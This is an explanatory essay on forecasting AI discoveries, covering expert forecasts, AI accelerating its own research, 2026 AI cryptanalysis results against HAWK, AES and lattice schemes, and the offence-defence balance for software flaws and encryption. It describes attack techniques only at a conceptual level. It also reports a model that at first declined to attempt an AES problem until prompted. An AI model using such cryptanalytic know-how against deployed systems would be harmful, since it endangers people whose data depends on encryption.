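The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 experts and about 60 "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In a survey that ended in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, and a commenter on the article pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them.

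So this miss was smaller than it sounds, but others went in the same direction. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year. The site argues that AI is an urgent danger, so it has a reason to pick forecasts that underestimated progress.

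The best comparison with the results of autumn 2026 is a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel answered it between 18 August and 15 September 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one of the problems, the Poincaré conjecture. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

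The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that his main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press coverage suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem.

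On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents and that its unreleased model needed 88 hours. Hassabis was roughly right about the date, and the press was right about the problem, but a different company made the announcement. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI's dispute over verification and credit with mathematicians who had published their own formal proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Problems, followed in November.

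These results don't yet prove the panel wrong. The forecasting question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. A solution published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly look accurate. But an assessor who took it as the chance of a discovery by 2027 would have been badly misled.

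Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also expected a long wait. On a question opened by the user isinlor (2020), the median date for an AI system to solve a Millennium problem independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal was June 2035 in November 2025, and December 2035 at another time (Metaculus, 2024). This is weak evidence about expert opinion, because about 20 people had made forecasts and the journal requirement pushes the date back. Expectations of AI in general were rising, however. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that its panel expected a larger impact from AI than it had nine months earlier.

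History is a poor guide to how long a new kind of solver would need for hard mathematical problems. Mayland noted that the Millennium problems had been around for about a century on average and that people had solved one. That record suggests very slow progress, but it covers only the work of human mathematicians.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Most forecasts extend a past trend, which works only while the causes of the trend stay much the same. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, progress begins to affect its own speed, and a small error in estimating that effect can make a forecast badly wrong.

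Cunningham and colleagues model this with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. They ask how much the yearly improvement in efficiency grows when efficiency is 1% higher, with the number of people and computing power held fixed. If the improvement grows by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without more people or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

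The table shows invented cases in which efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it each year. If φ is the strength of the feedback, efficiency after t years is (1 + (1 − φ) × t × ln 3)^(1/(1 − φ)), or 3^t when φ is 1.

| Strength of the feedback (φ) | Efficiency after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 times the original | 80 times |
| 1.0 | 3.0 times | 243 times |
| 1.1 | 3.2 times | about 2,900 times |

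Nobody could tell these cases apart after the first year, because published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year. By the fifth year, the highest forecast is 36 times the lowest.

There is strong evidence that AI is taking over research, but weaker evidence that this has made progress much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the company used its own models to rate it. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

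These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. They get this from three quantities whose product must exceed 1:

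- The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Ability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the logarithm of efficiency.
- The unknown quantity is how much each ECI point adds to research effort. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To roughly estimate how much each ECI point raises productivity, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9% on average. They consider the survey's fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true average may be lower still.

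An average can hide a recent rise, though. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The total would still be fourfold and the average 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. OpenAI told them nothing directly, but it said publicly in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

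A shortage of computing power may slow progress even if research labour becomes cheap. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so a company that added many automated researchers might not have enough computing power to keep most of them busy. Some better algorithms also help only in larger models, which need more computing power to train. Progress could also come in spurts, because if AI quickly improves one part of the training process, the parts it can't improve will soon limit further gains.

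An acceleration might also be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Forecasts for those fields could then be badly wrong while forecasts for medicine remained reasonable.

Forecasters disagree about how likely an acceleration is. In a pilot survey of only 18 people by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark could be right even if growth does not triple, because a system that can replace researchers may still be limited by the available computing power.

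### Falling research productivity

Economic history gives a reason to expect slower discovery. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers, and found it falling almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double in that time to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

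Cheap automated researchers could supply that extra effort, but a single large increase would not sustain faster growth for long. Suppose research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there, and ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured. Growth would start at ten times its old rate, then fall to five times within about two years and 1.6 times after ten years. It would stay at its initial speed only if the number of automated researchers kept growing rapidly. Even without that, the decade would bring as much progress as about 35 years at the old rate, with nearly 14 years' worth in the first two. Falling research productivity would therefore do little to rule out a sudden run of discoveries.

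This calculation tends to overstate the machines' output, because it assumes that ten times as many researchers discover ten times as much. Many would duplicate one another's work or wait for equipment. The assumption is most plausible in mathematics. If all of OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. A biology company could use as many agents to plan its experiments, but it would still have to wait just as long for its cell cultures to grow.

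## Breaking encryption by reasoning: the results of 2026

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and digital signatures, is probably the clearest test of whether abstract reasoning is dangerous in itself. Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and private messages, and it works only while certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Someone who found a fast enough way to solve them could break the encryption without a laboratory or materials. In 2026, AI systems found better attacks on several encryption and signature schemes, but none that threatens a system in use.

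### Public keys, lattices and quantum computers

In symmetric encryption, the sender and the recipient share a secret key. The most widely used method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its 128-bit version has 2^128 possible keys, a number with 39 digits, so nobody can try them all. But two parties without a shared key, such as a customer's browser and a bank's website, have to agree on one before they can use AES, and others may be listening when they do.

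Public-key encryption solves this problem. The bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, a method from 1977, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. For a product of 617 digits, the size used in RSA-2048, no known method would find the primes on ordinary computers in any useful time. Digital signatures also use a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

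In 1994 Peter Shor discovered that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could factor such numbers quickly. Nobody has built one large enough, but an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them if someone does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore began looking for "post-quantum" schemes, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. In 2024 it published standards that include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM.

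Both standards depend on lattices. A lattice is an endlessly repeating grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Different sets of steps can describe the same grid. In two dimensions, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach every point with whole-number coordinates, and so do the steps (5, 3) and (3, 2). Computing long steps from short ones is easy, but recovering the short ones becomes extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

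ML-KEM hides its secret in equations with small errors, and recovering the secret is closely related to lattice problems. If the secret is x = 4 and y = 7, an eavesdropper might see 3x + 5y ≈ 14 and 6x + 2y ≈ 3 on a clock with 17 hours, where each right-hand side is off by one. Without the errors, school algebra would reveal x and y. With hundreds of unknowns (the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512), the same algebra would multiply the errors until they hid the answer.

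Keys based on arbitrary lattices are large, so most designers use structured lattices, in which a few rows of numbers determine all the others. This makes keys about ten times smaller, according to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026). But the structure could also help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) raised this doubt in June, quoting the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. That analysis relied on the best known attacks not using the structure.

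Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, so a single new idea could lead to a much better attack. According to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management*, the case for lattices is that decades of cryptanalysis have produced no quantum method that does much better than ordinary ones.

### How an old theorem broke SIKE

Human mathematicians had already broken a post-quantum scheme in this way. In July 2022, NIST chose a scheme called SIKE for further study as a possible standard. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997.

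The secret in SIKE was a route through an enormous network of mathematical curves. The public key gave the end of the route, plus extra information that the two parties needed to agree on a shared key. Kani's theorem let Castryck and Decru use that information to check a guess about one part of the route without knowing the rest. In the smallest version, one party's route had 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there were about 3^137 possible routes, a number with 66 digits. Checking the steps separately takes only a few hundred tests.

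The attack took about an hour on a single processor core. The design behind SIKE dated from 2011, so for eleven years anyone who knew both the design and the theorem could in principle have combined them. Castryck and Decru could confirm their result by running a program, whereas Swanson's idea about fish oil needed a clinical trial.

### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a similar result by an AI system against the signature scheme HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates left in another NIST competition. Experts had reviewed it for two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

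HAWK's private key is a set of short steps for a lattice, and its public key describes the same lattice in a way that conceals those steps. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of extra symmetry of the lattice could recover the key with far less work. Their proof left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

Mythos Preview found it by using a symmetry of the number system on which HAWK is built. HAWK's numbers are sums such as 3 + 5z + 2z², where z is a fixed number. Replacing z with −z gives 3 − 5z + 2z² and preserves all the rules of addition and multiplication. Earlier attacks on related problems had used a different symmetry, which replaces z with 1/z. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the new attack in three steps:

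1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a second, smaller lattice. One of its shortest steps records how the private key changes when z becomes −z.
2. The attacker finds the shortest steps with an existing algorithm, which works unusually well here because the second lattice is almost as regular as a grid of cubes.
3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the right step into a private key that signs as well as the original.

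Much of this had already been published. The new steps were recognizing that the symmetry led to a lattice anyone could compute and working out that lattice's shape. The HAWK result is therefore a good example of a damaging conclusion that people could have drawn from published mathematics but hadn't.

| Version of HAWK | Operations before | Operations now | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million |
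| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 |

Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half. The dimension in which the attacker must do the hardest calculation does fall by roughly half, but the exponents in the table fall by only 28 to 41%. HAWK's designers would still have to double the size of its keys to restore the original security, and small keys were one of its main attractions.

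Straznickas and Weis recovered a complete HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. At the same rate, the older attack would have taken that server tens of thousands of years. But HAWK-256 exists only as a practice target for cryptanalysts. Against HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, a machine that performed 10^18 operations a second would still need about 10 million years. The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST has chosen as a standard. HAWK was only a candidate standard, so nobody had to change any software.

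The human contribution was small but not negligible. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly advised the agents on matters such as keeping track of ideas. One agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another made it work. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do for a non-specialist than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which an expert chose the approach. However, van Gent and Pulles had nearly identified where to look, and NIST had publicly asked for more study of this very problem.

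*Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, by Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), describes a separate attack whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the key size, provided that four unproven assumptions about numbers are true. If they are, this attack is far more fundamentally damaging than the one Mythos Preview found, which still takes exponential time.

### Seven rounds of AES

The July announcement also covered AES, which has probably received more scrutiny than any other cipher. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds, and cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos Preview found an attack on 7 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

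In the earlier attacks, the attacker built a huge table in advance, then had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look each of them up. Mythos Preview devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker needs to try only one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, which cancels part of the gain, but the model found other ways to reduce the work.

The attack is still useless in practice. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. It also doesn't work on the full 10 rounds.

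How the researchers got the result matters more to an assessor than the attack itself. At first the model didn't attempt the problem, and its response was that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and the model rewrote its own instructions to look for original ideas. Over the next three days it received only three substantive prompts, which mostly told it to keep the same target and aim for something worth publishing. An assessor who had accepted the first answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

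The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct, partly because neither was a cryptographer and nobody can run the attack. The HAWK-256 attack was much easier to trust because it produced a working key.

Mythos Preview also attacked LEA, a cipher for small, low-powered devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. Results like this suggest that the first cipher in real use that an AI breaks will be an obscure one. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in modern systems have had less scrutiny than they should have.

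### The lattice result of 30 November

Four months later, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for problems on the kind of structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Anthropic called it "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough and that its advantage then keeps growing. This does not establish which method is faster at any particular size.

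The best earlier methods take exponential time, so each fixed increase in the size n multiplies the work by the same factor. The new algorithm takes "quasi-polynomial" time, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows far more slowly. But it may take much more work when n is small. The table uses invented formulas, 2^(0.3n) for the old method and 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²) for the new one.

| Size n | Old method | New method |
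|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^2,000 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,915 | 2^3,920 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^314,573 | 2^8,000 |

In this example, the new method is much slower than the old one at 256 and 1,024 but becomes faster before 16,384. At that point both methods need far more computation than any conceivable computer could perform, so the faster one wouldn't let anyone break any encryption.

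CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the full formula for the running time as about n^(poly(k) × log n), where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 researchers, several of whom had received the results from Anthropic on 16 November.

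The algorithm is fast only when n grows and k stays small. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase security by adding blocks, which raises k. Because k appears in the exponent, each extra block makes the new attack much slower. Aaronson pointed this out in a post after reading the paper, and *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the post. He thought the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the extra computation that a larger k requires.

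Press accounts disagreed about how impractical the attack is. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that it would take a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* gave the same number as a count of operations. CIRG's statement shows that operations is the correct unit. It says the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Counts of qubits and operations can be very different because a computer can reuse the same qubits for many operations.

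NPR's conclusion is correct despite the mistake. A machine running at 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang would have performed only about 2^118 operations. At real key sizes, the new attack is also much slower than the best older ones, which are already far too slow to be practical.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

The algorithm exploits the structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Cryptographers had estimated the security of these schemes as if attackers could gain nothing from that structure. The Block reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and regards the result as "a limited signal" that somebody could find weaknesses in them. The company still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

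Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG says that other results in the release strengthen the theory behind them. Schemes that use unstructured lattices have been less popular because they are slower and have larger keys. Anthropic also found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured.

Other AI results concern the same mathematics. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these attacks are only slightly faster than exponential. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves another problem connected with lattices and discloses that GPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in a conversation in July. The paper explains that this is not an attack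 on lattice encryption, because the algorithm needs more quantum data than known methods of converting one problem into the other can supply. Still, it shows that an individual researcher with a commercial model could make progress close to Anthropic's.

Earlier claims of attacks on lattice-based cryptography give reason for caution. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts how Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack in April 2024 that alarmed cryptographers until reviewers found an error in its ninth step. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire Shor's algorithm, posted a draft with an even stronger claim. Three other researchers soon published a theorem against his approach. Simon revised his draft in October in response, but the three had not withdrawn their result, according to PostQuantum (2026).

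Anthropic's result has better support than either of those claims, since the company also released a formal version of the main claims in Lean. But Lean can only check the mathematics. Judging what the theorem means for a real key requires estimates of the computing resources an attack would need, which CIRG made partly with the help of AI models. Nobody can test the attack by running it either, because the quantum computers it would need don't exist. Ryan made this point to the Wall Street Journal, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports.

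### The week of rumours

In the days before publication, many people believed something much worse had happened. Word had spread among researchers after a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November. Aaronson had also recently predicted that some of AI's new algorithms would break current encryption. Knodel (2026) recalls in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that on 26 November Nature published a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough.

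The next day Aaronson announced on his blog that a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis was coming, but that it would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had co-written the HAWK paper, posted a link to a new website where CIRG promised a statement without giving its subject. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Weis then said the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

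Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes guesses that Anthropic could break either the new post-quantum standards or the public-key encryption already in wide use. For RSA, that would most likely have meant a fast way to factor large numbers. Nothing in the four papers supports these guesses, though they were not absurd after an autumn in which AI systems had settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The closest result was a separate paper of 23 November, which used AI to make a theoretical attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, but that attack still needs a large quantum computer.

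Part of the secret came out through an elementary mistake in cryptography. The cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title, a short fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Nobody can recover a text from a good hash, but anyone can guess the text and check whether its hash matches. Michael DeBono found the title this way with the help of two AI models, according to the post by Aaronson that Tsai quotes.

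By Monday the alarm had reached company boards and Congress. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, The Tech Portal reports. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before the papers appeared, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Cryptocurrency investors also worried, because anyone who can forge a digital signature can spend someone else's coins. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained an early copy, tried to calm them by announcing that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, neither of which uses lattice-based signatures.

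Afterwards The Block quoted Kobeissi asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, called the affair a "nothingburger". Knodel put more of the blame on the commentators, who could have waited for the disclosure.

Anthropic was right to show the work to outside experts first, because a false or exaggerated claim about encryption can itself do damage. But once dozens of people knew something was coming, secrecy about its general nature did more harm than good. The company could have said on Sunday that no deployed system was at risk without revealing anything an attacker could use. Aaronson had already said so on Friday, but readers had little reason to rely on a blogger's word while the company stayed silent.

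### A warning or a useful test

Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine that he expects more results like the lattice one, possibly in the systems people rely on most. He said that problems people had treated as safe for decades are now being re-examined "at machine speed". The trend supports him, since in July an AI system weakened a scheme that nobody used, and by November another had found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind standards that protect much of the world's web traffic.

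The new attack would have to improve enormously to become dangerous. The smallest version of ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2^128 keys. The attack needs more than 2^1000 operations, so it would have to reduce that number by a factor of at least 2^872, while the attack on HAWK-512 achieved a reduction of 2^42. Small refinements won't be enough, but a new idea about how the number of operations depends on k might be, since the attack on SIKE turned an impossible search into an hour's work. CIRG expects the lattice attack to improve in the near future but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake called the amount of computation it now needs "galactic" but warned that large constants in such attacks have tended to disappear.

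Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT sees the work as a healthy test. He told NPR that people with the most powerful AI models should try to break cryptography, because only that would make anyone trust it more. NIST runs its competitions for the same reason, and several earlier candidates besides SIKE failed during them. HAWK's weakness was found before anyone depended on the scheme, at a cost of about one engineer's annual salary.

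The case for trusting lattices has always been that clever people tried to break them and failed. A failed attempt by a very capable model should count as further evidence that they are secure. How much it counts depends on how hard the model tried, as the first runs on AES showed. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish which systems they failed to break, what they tried and how much effort they made.

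The results so far fit Vaikuntanathan's view better, because none of them gives an attacker anything to use today, and they leave time to act. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster and cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in view of what AI can do. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI also backed a fast transition. Ryan advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change. This is compatible with NIST's advice, because breaking RSA would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

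CIRG recommends hybrids for systems that can handle the overhead. A hybrid combines schemes based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break all of them. This is a sensible precaution against an unpredictable discovery, as long as the same idea doesn't break all the schemes.

This testing helps only if whoever finds a weakness reports it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, several weeks before publishing. An intelligence agency or criminal gang that found a practical attack on ML-KEM would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The search that weakened HAWK cost $100,000, so many such groups could run a similar one if they had a comparable model.

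## How a breakthrough could destabilise society

The damage from a discovery depends on more than what somebody has discovered. A practical attack on ML-KEM would be bad news in any case, but it would be far worse if criminals had been using it for a year before anyone else knew it existed. An assessor's last step is therefore to work out what would happen after an AI system found something dangerous. This mostly comes down to four questions:

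- Who holds the discovery?
- How fast will it spread?
- How long will it take to protect people from it?
- What will others do when they learn about it, or merely suspect it?

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. If the software's maker learns of the flaw first, its engineers can write a fix before anybody attacks. But releasing the fix also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Patients remain at risk until their hospital installs the update. If rumours of the flaw get out early, some hospitals may switch the software off, which could delay treatment even without an attack.

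The table gives rough answers on spread and protection for four kinds of discovery.

| Discovery | How it spreads | Time needed for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a common program | Instantly, once someone has written an attack | Days to months |
| Fast way to break RSA | As a paper or a program | Years |
| Design for a dangerous new virus | The design spreads easily, but the skill to make it does not | Months to years |
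| Way to locate submarines | Slowly, because it needs sensors and ships | Years, if protection is possible |

### Attack before defence

A breakthrough could disrupt society most directly if attackers use it before defenders can protect themselves. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a test of this risk for encryption. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the current encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

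Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 8 years, and its current encryption will be broken 12 years from now. Messages sent in the first two years will no longer need to be secret by then. But an eavesdropper who recorded the messages sent between years 2 and 8 will be able to read them while they are still sensitive, so 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 years of messages are exposed.

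If the break comes today, z is zero and 18 years of secrets are exposed. Ten of those years are in the past, and no update can protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The organisation could protect the secrets of the next eight years by not sending them, if it can work that way for that long.

For most digital signatures, only the time needed to replace them and the time until they can be broken matter, because recordings made before the break don't help a forger. An organisation that needs eight years to replace its signatures will finish four years early if the break comes in 12 years. If the break comes today, a forger could pass off a malicious software update as the manufacturer's own at any time in those eight years.

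Official timetables are about as slow as this example. In March 2025 the NCSC gave British organisations until 2028 to find out where they use vulnerable encryption, until 2031 to replace it in the most important places, and until 2035 to finish. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would also disallow RSA after 2035. An organisation that finishes in 2035 and needs ten years of secrecy is safe only if nobody breaks its old encryption before 2045. Planners chose these dates with quantum computers in mind. Outsiders can partly track the progress of those machines, but a mathematical shortcut could arrive without such warning.

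Repairing software takes much less time, but still far longer than an attack. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that after a fix became available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of their flaws that the American government lists as already under attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours. In 55 days, an attacker could make about 85 attempts of that length one after another, or thousands at the same time.

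These comparisons leave out that defenders can also use AI to search for flaws, and can start before any attacker does. Military theorists have long asked whether attack or defence gains more when both sides have better tools.

### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how it changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. They concluded that, for both invasions and the search for software flaws, extra investment favours attack at first and defence later.

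In an invasion, a small defending army can't cover the whole border, so the attacker concentrates its forces at a weak point. If both armies grow, the attacker can at first push more troops through. But the border stays the same length and only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place, so eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, France's fortifications, which did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to close it.

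For software, suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of usable ones is

A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 of them at random. On average, the attacker will have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have 25, the highest average possible when the two sides are evenly matched. If each finds all 100, the attacker will have none.

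This result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would help the defender. Another is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people with little or no coding experience now create software with AI, and that some of it ends up in company systems.

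The formula also assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If the defender repairs only a fraction f of the flaws it finds in time, the attacker is left with A × (1 − fD/N) usable flaws. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs 90% | If it repairs half |
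|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 24 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, a defender who repairs 90% of the flaws it finds eventually benefits, but one who repairs only half never does, because the number of flaws the attacker can exploit keeps rising. Whether AI eventually favours defence may therefore depend more on how quickly people install repairs than on how good the models become at finding flaws.

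The automated search for software flaws still seems to be at an early stage, when attackers gain. Woodward and Rogoyski note Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, which suggests that a great many remained. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expected such searching to favour defenders decisively if the tools ever found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

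The theory is less encouraging for encryption. A cipher may have a single decisive weakness, so a defender can't make it gradually safer by finding more of its flaws. Even if the defender finds the weakness first, fixing it takes years.

### A decisive advantage for one state or company

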